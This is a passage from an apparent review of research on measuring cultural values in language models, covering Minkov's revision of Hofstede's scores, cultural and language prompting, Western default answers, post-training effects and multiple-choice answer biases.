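Minkov, who had worked with Hofstede on indulgence and long-term orientation, came to think that the whole model needed rebuilding. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (2017), he wrote that researchers had never fully replicated the model. His new data came from a survey of 52,974 people in 56 countries, which he and his colleagues also used for *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (2017).

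Minkov's version keeps only two dimensions. He merged power distance into individualism because the two are statistically indistinguishable across countries, reworked long-term orientation under the name "flexibility", and removed masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. He also left out indulgence, though he never explicitly rejected it. Collectivism now means pressure to conform, striving for power and status, and privileges for one's own group. Some of the questions are odd measures of this, such as those that count people as more individualist if they arrive on time for meetings and more collectivist if they want fame. Minkov and his colleagues admitted that part of their measure was "not strongly convincing".

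The Culture Factor, a consultancy formerly called Hofstede Insights, adopted the new scores for individualism and long-term orientation on 16 October 2023 and kept Hofstede's scores for the other four dimensions. On individualism, the United States fell from 91 to 60, while Japan rose from 46 to 62. The gap between the United States and China, which had scored 20, also shrank, because the revision generally moved East Asian scores towards the middle of the scale or beyond it.

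Hofstede's official website still has the old scores. His son Gert Jan Hofstede, who runs it, objects in *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool* that Minkov's individualism is a different concept with the same name and doesn't belong with the other dimensions. A paper that compares a model with "Hofstede's scores" could therefore be using either set, and the choice can reverse the result. The next table shows how far three possible individualism scores are from the two countries' scores. The lowest, 7, is Mistral Large's default score with Luther and Brown's constants.

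| Model's score | US, old | Japan, old | US, new | Japan, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 6 | 39 | 25 | 23 |
| 50 | 41 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 7 | 84 | 39 | 53 | 55 |

With the old scores, the first model looks much closer to the United States than to Japan, and the other two look closer to Japan. The new scores reverse all three results, but the differences are then too small to mean much.

The revision also changes total distances. A model that scores 50 on all six dimensions is 109 points from the United States in the old table. Replacing only the US individualism score with the revised one reduces the distance to 78, which turns a "soft" alignment into a "strong" one by Luther and Brown's thresholds.

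Role-play is affected even more, and the unknown constants can't explain a mismatch here because they cancel out when two roles are compared. If a model scores 45 points higher on individualism when playing an American than when playing a Japanese person, it reproduces the old gap exactly. The new table shows almost no gap, so by that table the model is repeating a stereotype.

### Which individualism scores to believe

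The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* offers two possible reasons for the fall in the American score. One is that inequality has grown in the United States, which seems an unlikely explanation. The other is that IBM's American sample consisted mostly of white employees, who still score as more individualist than Hispanic Americans, while the new survey's sample followed the census. The list omits the most obvious reason, which is that Minkov asked different questions. The two tables can't show how much Americans or Japanese people have changed.

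Komisarof and Akaliyski are co-authors but disagree about how collectivist Japan is. Komisarof, an American who has lived there for 27 years, finds it clearly more collectivist than the United States. Akaliyski, who comes from Eastern Europe and has worked closely with Minkov, finds it far more individualist than its reputation suggests. The answer depends largely on which groups count. The extended family has become less important in Japan, but many people are intensely loyal to a company or a university club. Japan therefore looks individualist if collectivism is about family, religion and ethnic group, but much less so if it includes any group that demands loyalty.

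It is fairly clear that other international measures put Japan and the United States close together on individualism, whereas Hofstede's scores put them 45 points apart. Japan comes out slightly more collectivist than the United States on GLOBE's measure of loyalty within groups and slightly less so on Schwartz's measure, and a third index gives both countries the same score. Even in Hofstede's own table, Japan was slightly more individualist than the median country, though he often used it as an example of collectivism.

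*Individualism–Collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, 2025) has since presented another index, based on WVS and European Values Study data for 102 countries and territories. The United States and Japan are 2.2 points apart on it, according to *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025), a summary for the University of Sussex. The researchers estimate that Hofstede's scores overstated individualism in English-speaking countries by 27 points and collectivism in East Asia by 22. Minkov co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for his earlier revision, but it uses largely different questions.

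In the study's *Online Supplementary Materials*, the new index correlates more strongly than Hofstede's with all 28 of the other national statistics tested. The correlation with perceived freedom from corruption is 0.87 for the new index and 0.69 for Hofstede's, and with gender equality it is 0.73 and 0.47. The gender equality comparison is a bit unfair because the new index includes questions about whether men should have priority for jobs. But the new index also correlates more strongly with statistics that overlap less obviously with its questions, such as life expectancy (0.80 against 0.52).

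A researcher who wants to know whether a model resembles Americans or East Asians should probably stop using the old individualism scores. Switching to Minkov's newer scores would also mean giving the model the newer questions, because the VSM 2013 formula is meant to measure Hofstede's concept, and its questions about job security and interesting work have little to do with Minkov's.

### What a score can mean for a model

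Even if the country scores were perfect, comparing a model with them would be a problem, because a model isn't a society or a sample of people. Hofstede's view of his dimensions helps with this problem. He used to write "culture doesn't exist" on the board for new students, and he argued that dimensions don't exist either. He saw them as constructs that researchers should keep only as long as they help to explain and predict behaviour.

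By that standard, a model could be given a power distance score, which would be useful if it predicted something else about the model, such as how often it advises junior employees to keep quiet. But the evidence for the country scores can't be applied to models, because it consists largely of correlations with things like national wealth and corruption, which models don't have. Researchers therefore need new evidence about how models behave.

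Researchers also can't assume that the questions grouped into a dimension for countries belong together for models. Countries may combine certain values because they share a history, a religion or a level of wealth. Models differ for other reasons, such as the mix of training text and the preferences of their developers. To find out which answers go together across models, a researcher would need many models that are reasonably independent of one another. That independence is doubtful because so many developers train on the same web pages.

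Until someone does this, "the model has low power distance" is too strong a claim. A safer one is that the model's answers to certain questions, asked in a certain way, were closer to one country's average than to another's. Even for countries, The Culture Factor says that "without comparison, a country score is meaningless."

### Whether models should match surveys at all

Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that researchers are wrong to compare models with survey statistics. They define culture as what a group regards as its own, which often has nothing to do with the categories surveys use. For example, people in Portugal love fado music whatever their level of education. They also object that matching one country's statistics implies that a model can handle only one culture at best.

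As an alternative, they had Portuguese students write factual questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, without naming the country. The final test has 327 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% correctly, and 78% when a general instruction told it to assume a Portuguese context. The missing context evidently caused many of its errors. Llama 70B got 26%, while Gervásio 70B, a version with extra training for Portuguese, got 40%. On questions adapted from an older test, which do name the country, their scores differed by less than two points.

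This test is clever, but it measures factual knowledge, and a model can know who the first king of Portugal was and still give a Portuguese user advice that would suit only an American family. The objection about handling one culture applies to default answers, which can't match every country at once, but not to cultural prompting, where the researcher tests the same model on many countries. The fado example doesn't show that surveys are useless for measuring values, because people of different ages and classes often disagree about values. A 2024 study by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, one of those criticized, at least tried to capture such disagreement by comparing models with real participants grouped by sex, education, class and age.

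The best argument for surveys is that questions about values have no correct answer, so it is better to ask a thousand Portuguese people about obedience in children than to rely on a researcher's impression of the Portuguese view. The model and the people answer the same questions on the same scale, and the survey data are often public, so others can check the comparison. Survey researchers also know a lot about how people respond to these questions, including which ones work badly. But a model's training text probably contains the questionnaires and many published results, so the model may reproduce a country's figures without being able to apply the values behind them to a new situation.

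Other surveys have some advantages over Hofstede's as a yardstick for models. The World Values Survey (WVS) has representative samples and repeats its questions, so researchers can compare a recent model with recent answers. However, its coverage of sensitive topics is uneven. The latest wave has no data from Egypt, Tajikistan or Uzbekistan on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Many WVS questions also concern tolerance and equality, which developers deliberately train into assistants, so a model may come out closer to Sweden than to the United States for reasons that have little to do with Swedish text. GLOBE has separate collectivism scales for close groups and institutions, which would help with a case like Japan, but it is narrower because it focuses on leadership and organisations. Schwartz's country dimensions, such as autonomy against embeddedness in a group, agree closely with WVS-based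 measures of individualism (a correlation of 0.92 across 37 countries, compared with 0.70 for Hofstede's scores). His questionnaire is also meant for individuals, so it suits studies that simulate individual people. The WVS is probably the best choice for comparing a model with whole countries, if only because researchers can go back to the individual answers.

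## Giving the survey to a model: prompts, languages and findings

The first language models that researchers tested with these surveys could only fill in a missing word, not answer a question. Arnav Arora, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Isabelle Augenstein therefore rewrote Hofstede and World Values Survey (WVS) questions as statements with a gap in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022). One began "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is", and the model had to complete it with "important" or "unimportant". They tested three multilingual models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R) in 13 languages, each spoken mainly in one country. The answers differed between languages, but Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, who review this early work, report that the differences didn't match those between the countries' survey results. Another team later repeated the test with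 the model mT5 and found only weak correlations with human answers.

ChatGPT made it possible to ask a model the survey questions directly. In 2023, Yong Cao and colleagues gave it Hofstede's questionnaire and told it which country's people to answer for. They compared prompts in English with prompts in the country's own language, using five languages in all. ChatGPT's answers were closest to American values, but prompting in the local language generally moved them closer to that country's values. The study tested only one model, through a website that didn't let the researchers control the temperature.

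Masoud and colleagues tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same year and concluded that GPT-4 was particularly good at adapting to China. When GPT-4 played people from the United States, China and the Arab countries, it ranked China correctly among the three on four of the six dimensions, but never ranked the United States or the Arab countries correctly. Random guessing would rank a given country correctly a third of the time, and would do so on at least four of six dimensions about one time in ten. With nine combinations of model and region, one such result is unsurprising. Averaged over the models, 81% of rankings were wrong for the United States, 67% for China and 82% for the Arab countries, compared with 67% for guessing.

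*Auditing and Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2023), by Yan Tao and colleagues, compared several GPT models' answers to ten World Values Survey questions, asked in English, with answers from 107 countries. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country brought the newer models' answers closer to that country's in most cases, but sometimes moved them further away.

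In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), Zhong and colleagues varied the prompt, the language and the model separately. A model's Hofstede scores stayed similar when the prompt changed within one language, but differed notably between languages. Differences in scores between models were correlated with differences in how well the models generate text. Small models' scores therefore need to be read with caution, because a model that misunderstands the questions can seem to have an unusual culture.

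### Getting a usable answer

VSM 2013 includes questions about how often the respondent feels nervous, how good their health is and how proud they are of their citizenship. A model may reply that it is an AI and has no health or country. To measure how often this happens, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté gave ten models all 24 VSM questions and 39 from the WVS in eleven languages, which produced 332,640 responses. When the prompt didn't mention a point of view, GPT-4 gave a usable number only 55% of the time, while Qwen always gave one. The question about national pride had the fewest usable answers.

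Usable answers can also be misleading. When asked how important leisure time is in its life, GPT-4 sometimes answered 1 (very important) and sometimes explained that an AI doesn't need leisure and answered 4 (not at all important). The average of the two, 2.5, doesn't represent a human's view or an AI's. The other models showed similar patterns, so Rigouts Terryn and Bulté excluded all answers without a stated point of view from their main analysis.

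Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. Zhong and colleagues recorded a neutral 3 when a model didn't answer such a question. This keeps the formulas working but can change a score a lot. If a model that would have answered "very proud" (1) declines, the 3 adds 50 points to its long-term orientation score. Leaving out the unanswered questions is more honest, but the researcher may then be unable to calculate the dimension.

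Researchers can also reword the questions, as Luther and Brown did slightly for all 24. For example, a researcher can ask how often the average person feels nervous instead of how often "you" do. Most models will answer that, but the question is now about other people, and a calm person may well believe that most people are nervous.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté kept the questions but changed the instructions. Their prompt began "I know you are an AI without personal preferences or experiences" and told the model not to repeat this. It then asked for an answer from the perspective of a human, or of a person from a named country. GPT-4's rate of usable answers rose to 75% for "a human", although it was only 36% in Persian. For a named nationality, it rose to 96% in English. This seems the best option for comparing models with survey participants, since the questions stay the same. But "a human"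 is already a role, and users don't normally start a conversation by assigning one.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares prompts that state the user's country, assign the model a persona from that country, or ask in the third person how people there would answer. Across 21,008 answers, the framing strongly affected how closely the models matched real people.

Some results are less sensitive to framing. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested how well four models, including GPT-5, could predict survey participants' ratings of everyday behaviour. Every model understated the differences between societies, both with the original prompt and with two reworded prompts that, for instance, asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in a society. The estimates did change with the population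 described in the prompt. When the prompt specified students, who made up most of the survey's participants, GPT-5's estimates for the average situation correlated at only 0.73 with those for the general population.

### Naming a country

Cultural prompting is easy to set up and requires nothing from the user. A developer can add a line such as "Your role is an average person from Japan" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. The line clearly changes the model's answers, but how much more accurate it makes them is less clear.

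Rigouts Terryn and Bulté correlated the Hofstede scores of ten models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, with the published scores across eleven countries. The table gives the average correlation over the models. For the first column, the researchers asked the models only for a human perspective. "Local language" means that the prompt was in the country's own language, such as Turkish for Turkey.

| Dimension | Local language, no country named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
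|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Power distance | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Naming the country in English works best on every dimension. It works suspiciously well on individualism, indulgence and power distance, since real people's answers to the same questions correlated with the published scores at only 0.17 to 0.28 in Gerlach and Eriksson's study. Part of the gap may come from the choice of countries, because eleven very different countries are easier to rank than the 51 in the human data. But the models probably also learned the scores, or the matching national reputations, from their training text. Much of the writing about Hofstede's dimensions is in English, which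 could also explain why English prompts work best.

A correlation only shows whether the countries come out in roughly the right order. The distances between the models' scores and the published ones are much less impressive. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, had ten models play an average person from each of 20 countries in each of 20 languages. Five of the models were American and five Chinese. The researchers noticed that India seemed well aligned only because its scores are close to the international average, so they introduced a "deviation ratio":

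deviation ratio = (distance of the country from the average of all 20 countries) ÷ (distance of the models' answers from the country)

A high ratio means that the models come close to a country that is itself unusual. The United States had a ratio of 1.99, compared with 1.13 for Germany, 1.03 for Japan, and 1.02 for both India and Spain. Bangladesh had the lowest, at 0.59.

Sukiennik and colleagues use the ratio to rank countries and models, but it can also be compared with a baseline of 1, which represents no skill. A model that ignored the country's name and always gave the average scores of the 20 countries would have a ratio of exactly 1 for every country, because its distance from each country would equal that country's distance from the average. Fifteen of the 20 countries had a ratio below 1, which means the models' role-play was further from those countries' published scores than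 the average profile would have been.

Luther and Brown's results fail a similar test. They counted cultural prompting as a success because it reduced the total distance to the six target countries for seven of their eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell 24%, from 1,037 to 792 points (the paper gives 31%). GPT-4 had the lowest total, 668, but a respondent who scored 50 on every dimension for every country would have a total of about 657. The models' totals depend on the constants in the formulas, so other constants might have produced lower totals. As reported, though, the results don't show that the role-play was accurate.

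The correlations can be good while the distances are poor if models get the direction of a country's difference right but not its size. Luther and Brown found that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 changed their scores the most between roles and seemed to change them too much. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's averages show the same pattern on individualism. In English, the models scored the United States about 81 points above China, compared with 71 in Hofstede's table, and about 76 points above Japan, compared with 45. (On the revised scores that The Culture Factor uses, Americans and Japanese are almost level.) On long-term orientation, the models gave China and the United States practically the same score, although the published gap is 61 points.

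A model can easily exaggerate differences between countries because it tends to give the same answer in nearly every run. If changing its role changes that answer, its average moves by about a whole point on the answer scale, whereas two countries' averages usually differ by only a fraction of a point.

Sukiennik and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models' scores when role-playing 20 countries all lay close together near the middle of every scale. This may be because of how they converted the scores to a range from 0 to 100, which they don't explain. If 0 and 100 stood for the lowest and highest scores that the formula allows, even perfect role-play would produce scores clustered near the middle, because real countries take up only a small part of that range. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté did use the full theoretical range, so the same caution applies to their description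 of their models' Hofstede scores as fairly neutral.

In Luther and Brown's study, naming the country reduced the total distance for the United States, India, Japan and China by between 13% and 22% and changed little for Iran, but increased it by 14% for France. Every model that played a French person scored closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. Hofstede's France unusually combines high individualism (71) with high power distance (68) and very high uncertainty avoidance (86). The models may have treated France as a generic Western democracy, which would fit their tendency to answer, in Western roles, that employees may break a company rule when it is in the company's interest. The size of the effect again depends on the constants.

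The WVS avoids the constants, and on its questions the models imitated some nationalities much better than others. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared the models' answers to 23 WVS questions with those of real people. When the models played Dutch people in English, their answers had a correlation of 0.92 with those of real Dutch people. The figure was 0.87 for Americans, 0.48 for Egyptians, 0.32 for Turks and 0.20 for Indians. The "Indian" answers correlated far better with those of real Americans (0.72) than with those of real Indians.

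On moral questions, the gap between the most and least permissive countries was also usually two to four times smaller in the models' answers than in real people's answers. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), Indians rate parents beating children at 3.6 on average, while the models gave 1.8 for India. Developers presumably want the lower rating, but anyone who uses a model to simulate Indian survey participants will get the wrong answer.

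Newer models do not clearly avoid the problem. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, which includes GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reports that naming a country often changes the answers substantially, but not always toward the answers that country's people give.

Better prompts might help. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) compares hand-written cultural prompts with prompts that software rewrites automatically to improve a score. The software could find a prompt that reproduces the survey figures but is useless for anything else, so this approach needs testing on questions not used in the search.

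Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, changed the internal activity of three open models directly, sometimes adding a country prompt. How far they could shift a model varied a lot between models and between the four target cultures. Shifting a model along one of the WVS's two main dimensions also shifted it along the other. The two dimensions are correlated in human data as well, so the models may have learned a real pattern, but this correlation makes precise adjustments difficult.

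### Changing the language

A user who writes in Turkish gives the model a clue about their background without stating it. The best reason to study prompt language is that it is much closer to normal use than role-play is. But it is a flawed way to measure values, because a different answer in Turkish may reflect the translation or the model's weaker Turkish rather than Turkish values.

Even official translations aren't always equivalent. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed that the English WVS asks about "having casual sex", while the German version specifies frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships and the Arabic one refers to sex outside a formal marriage. Since human participants answered these same versions, the official wording is still the right one for comparing a model with people, but it is less suitable for comparing a model's German answers with its Arabic ones.

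Changing the language of the prompt altered the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but mostly not in the direction Hofstede's scores predict. When no country was named, the average correlation with his scores was only 0.10. On two of the VSM questions, answers varied three to five times as much across languages as across nationalities in English. This seems more likely to reflect differences in how the models interpreted the translated questions than cultural differences they had learned, which would probably also have appeared when the models were asked in English to answer as people from the same countries.

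The question about religion shows how unpredictable the effect can be. Almost all Egyptians call religion very important in their lives, averaging 1.03 on a scale from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"). Asked in Arabic to answer as a human, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 1.00 and DeepSeek-V3 gave 3.50. DeepSeek rated religion as more important when asked in Chinese than in Arabic.

Combining the local language with a named country gave mixed results. For ranking countries on Hofstede's dimensions, it was clearly worse than English with a named country (0.28 against 0.53). For matching a country's overall pattern of WVS answers, the two were practically equal, with average correlations of 0.57 and 0.55, while the local language alone reached 0.47. Sometimes only the combination worked. When the models played a Japanese person in Japanese, they rated casual sex as notably less justifiable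 than they did with the language or the persona alone, which brought them closer to Japanese opinion.

This conflicts with Cao and colleagues' early finding that the local language helps, but most of the other evidence supports Rigouts Terryn and Bulté. AlKhamissi and colleagues got no consistent improvement from Arabic prompts in 2024, and Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found none from Russian, Turkish or Chinese prompts in 2023. In Kharchenko and colleagues' study, only GPT-4o's answers on individualism correlated significantly with the human scores, and only in widely used languages.

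*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* separates the two influences more cleanly. Its researchers combined four societies with four survey languages to compare, for example, how a model describes the same society in English and in Arabic. Prompts in other languages sometimes made the models distinguish more strongly between societies, but the distinctions weren't consistently more accurate. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* uses a similar design with English and Chinese.

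Sukiennik and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. They write that a country's own language typically improved a model's alignment, but also that English prompts gave the best alignment on average. When they split the models by origin, English and Chinese prompts worked best for the American models, and the other languages worked slightly better for the Chinese ones. Overall, it would be unwise to rely on the language of a prompt to bring out the values of its speakers. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale argue more generally, in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, that a model can communicate well in a language without representing its speakers' culture appropriately.

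### Conversations and repeated runs

Researchers also have to decide whether to ask all the questions in one conversation or start a new one for each question. Libovický used one conversation, while Luther and Brown, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, used separate ones. None of them tried both with the same model, so it isn't known how much the choice affects the scores.

The number of runs probably matters less than it seems. Sukiennik and colleagues asked each question three times at temperature 0, where the answers should be almost identical anyway. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté used twelve runs, ten at temperature 1 and two at temperature 0. Half of the runs had an empty system prompt and the other half had "you are a helpful assistant". Even so, 87% of the answers to a given prompt matched the most common one, ranging from 76% for Llama 3.1 to 94% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A researcher with a limited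 budget would therefore learn more from framing the question a second way than from running the same version another fifty times.

Masoud and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare several combinations of temperature and top-p, a setting that limits the model's choice to the most likely words. Their standard combination, a temperature of 0.5 with a top-p of 0, agreed least with the country rankings, and a temperature of 0 with a top-p of 1 did better. But both combinations should make the model pick the most likely word every time, so they should give nearly the same answers. The difference is more likely to be noise, which a comparison of three regions can easily produce, than an effect of the settings.

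### Which countries the default answers resemble

The studies disagree about whether models are American by default. Five of Luther and Brown's eight models were closest to the United States when the prompt named no country, with total distances from 52 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 114 for Claude Opus 4. Tao and colleagues found a broader resemblance to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models leaned towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Sukiennik and colleagues describe a middle position, but they named a country in every prompt, so their study doesn't measure default answers.

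Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared their models with different sets of countries. Luther and Brown used six, of which only France and the United States were Western, so a model with Dutch values might well have appeared closest to the United States. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's eleven countries included the Netherlands and Germany but not Britain, Canada or Sweden. Tao and colleagues included by far the most countries, so their description is probably the most reliable, though it applies to older GPT models.

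When Rigouts Terryn and Bulté asked in English for a human perspective, the models' WVS answers correlated at 0.82 with those of Americans and at 0.81 with those of both the Dutch and the Germans. These figures are too close to justify calling the models American. When the models were asked in Russian, their answers were slightly closer to those of the Dutch (0.77) and the Germans (0.76) than to those of Americans (0.71), and far from those of Russians (0.23). The models' answers also resembled those of Japanese people, which is less surprising than it looks because Japanese answers to these 23 questions correlate strongly with American, Dutch and German ones. The pattern appeared in all ten models, wherever their developers were based.

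The choice of questions matters too. Ten of the 23 are about whether things like divorce, abortion and homosexuality are justifiable, and the researchers picked them because countries disagree about them. The models' answers were often more liberal than those of any large country. They rated homosexuality at 8.7 out of 10 on average, and at 9.9 in the prompts for the United States, where people give it 6.5. Only the Dutch, at 9.0, came close. In 98% of their answers, the models put protecting the environment before economic growth, whereas more than half of the participants in the United States, Japan, Egypt and Russia chose growth. Such answers look more like those of a young, educated, secular person in a rich country than those of an average American.

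So the default on WVS questions can fairly be called "Western", but "American" is too specific. Even "Western" is hard to justify on Hofstede's dimensions, because the nearest country depends on the unknown constants.

### Where in training the default arises

A Western default could come from the text used in pre-training or from the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Sukiennik and colleagues found that models were better aligned with countries that have larger economies and whose languages make up more of the web, which suggests that the default comes from the pre-training text. But the United States is so far ahead of the other 19 countries on both alignment and web content that it could produce most of that correlation by itself.

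Other evidence doesn't fit a simple explanation based on the amount of text. Of the eleven languages in Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's study, Llama 3.1 officially supports only English, German, Hindi and Portuguese, but its answers matched those of Dutch and Japanese people much better than those of Indians and Brazilians. Arora and colleagues' models, which had only been pre-trained, didn't reflect the values of each language's speakers either.

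Later training also seems to matter. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with American opinion polls and found that the models trained on human feedback resembled the public least. Masoud and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 2, one trained to chat in English and the other in Chinese. When asked about national pride as an American, a Chinese person and an Arab person, the Chinese version answered "very proud" each time. The English version answered "not very proud" as the American and gave no answer for the other two. Both versions started from the same pre-trained model, so the difference must have arisen later. Language may not be the cause, however, because different people trained the two versions on different material.

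Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested the effect of later training experimentally. They used CDEval, a set of everyday situations based on Hofstede's six dimensions, each with two reasonable courses of action. For individualism, one option favours personal choice and the other favours the group. They trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer each end of each dimension, so each model had twelve training runs. They kept all situations about work and family out of the training, along with a third of the others, to see whether the preference would spread to new topics.

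Early in the first pass through the training questions, the models chose the trained side in nearly all the new situations, including those about work and family. This happened for both ends of all six dimensions, even when the model had originally leaned the other way. The effect also carried over to answers in the model's own words, although the training had used only multiple-choice questions. The three common training methods tested all had this effect.

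The mathematics of reward-based training shows how a small preference can become a nearly fixed default. In the standard method, developers reward preferred answers but penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(β × reward of y)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two answers were equally likely at first, and one has a reward that is higher by 0.1 because a small majority of raters prefers it. With β = 10, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 50, it rises to more than 99%, and the minority's preferred answer practically disappears.

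The training also made the models worse at cultural prompting. Before training, they could follow instructions to favour either end of a dimension. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side whatever the instructions said. Dierking and colleagues then gave the models a description of one side and asked only which of the two actions matched it. When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed this simpler test. So the models had mostly lost the ability to tell which answer the instruction called for, and only a small share of failures looked like refusals. Further training on the matching task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged. This suggests that developers could give a model a clear default without making it bad at representing other views.

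The experiment shows that later training can create a cultural default, but it doesn't show that the defaults in commercial models arose this way. Dierking and colleagues deliberately pushed their models in a single direction, whereas companies train for many goals at once, and raters seldom mention their own values when they explain why they prefer an answer. Tao and colleagues also found that newer GPT models followed cultural prompts better than older ones, so commercial training doesn't always reduce this ability. The most direct test would be to give the same survey to a model before and after each stage of its training. Outside researchers can do this only when a developer publishes the intermediate versions. For a model that has only been pre-trained, they may have to use Arora and colleagues' older fill-in-the-blank method.

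## How the answer format shapes the answer

Nearly all the researchers who measured default answers or tested cultural prompting used closed-ended questions, for good reasons. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that survey organisations have already published their questions and many people's answers, which researchers can compare with a model's. To make the same comparison with a new open-ended question, they would first have to survey people in every country. Scoring a circled number is also free and involves no judgement, and anyone can repeat the run and check the result. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that a fixed-choice test misses much of what a model would say in its own words, but defends it as "a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison".

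These advantages matter little if the model picks an option for reasons unrelated to the question. This happens in several ways, and each needs a different check.

### Preferring a letter or a position

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey on topics such as education and health insurance. They measured how likely each model was to answer "A", "B" and so on with the options in different orders. Every model had a substantial bias involving the letter A, strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer.

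After the researchers averaged over the different orders of the options, models that were only pre-trained spread their answers almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. The answers of models with further training varied more but remained closer to an even spread than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

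Random answers can distort cultural comparisons because they are closer to some countries' answers than to others'. Suppose people in one country divide 30/30/20/20 over four options, and people in another divide 70/20/5/5. A model that picks at random has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.02 from the first country and 0.60 from the second, so it looks well aligned with the first even though its answers reflect no values. Using about 2,300 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS) and the Pew Research Center, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models appeared more aligned with a country the more evenly its people divided over the options.

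The finding probably applies less to current chat models, which tend to give the same answer in nearly every run. The census questions are also a poor fit for a model, since it has no sex or income to report. But a strong preference for one answer letter can affect any model, including one that never answers at random.

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, studied models' preference for certain option letters using knowledge questions, where one option is correct and the preference is easier to see. They spread the correct answers equally over A, B, C and D, but LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. GPT-3.5 favoured C, at 32.3%. When the researchers moved every correct answer to A, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 53% to 68%.

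An option's letter affected GPT-3.5's answers more than the option's position did. Shuffling the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, barely changed the model's imbalance (from 5.5 to 5.1 on the researchers' measure). Removing the letters and having the model write out its choice reduced the imbalance to 1.0. In some other models, a preference for certain positions remained.

Zheng and colleagues model the effect as a product:

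probability of choosing a letter ∝ preference for the letter × preference for the answer beside it

Suppose a model prefers "no" to "yes" by 60% to 40%, but prefers the letter A to B by 70% to 30%. If "yes" is option A, the model answers "yes" 61% of the time. If "yes" is option B, it answers "yes" 22% of the time. The average of the two orders is 42%, close to the true 40%. At temperature 0, the model would always answer "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, so a researcher who used only one order would see a perfectly consistent answer.

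Much of this research looked only at the probabilities of the first word of the answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares these with models' written answers and concludes that models trained to follow instructions are more robust than the earlier work suggested. Larger models also seem more robust. In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the order of the options had minimal effect on GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B but a clear effect on ChatGPT and Llama 3 8B.

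Recent models still have a position bias. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 versions of open-weight models, including Qwen3.6, by showing them pairs of options in both orders. All 18 versions with enough usable answers significantly preferred one position. They chose the first option from about 39% to 66% of the time, whereas an unbiased model would choose it half the time. The typical bias was 7 to 8 percentage points toward one position or the other, which is enough to decide a close comparison.

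### Scale-use bias

Some people give high ratings to almost everything, and others stay near the middle of any scale. Survey researchers detect such habits with reversed questions. Someone who agrees with "I enjoy big parties" should disagree with "I prefer to spend my evenings alone", so agreement with both suggests a habit of agreeing.

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models and compared the results with those of thousands of people. People's scores on normal and reversed questions were negatively correlated, as expected (−0.69 to −0.82). The models' scores were positively correlated (0.61 to 0.81), so a model that rated one kind of statement highly usually rated its opposite highly too. Such answering habits accounted for 81–90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared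 with 9–16% in people's. Without the reversed questions, the models would have looked very consistent.

Hofstede's formulas partly protect against a model's general tendency to choose higher or lower numbers, because they always subtract one average answer from another. A model that chooses a number one step higher on every question gets the same six scores. The shift cancels out only if none of the original answers is 5, because a 5 can't go any higher.

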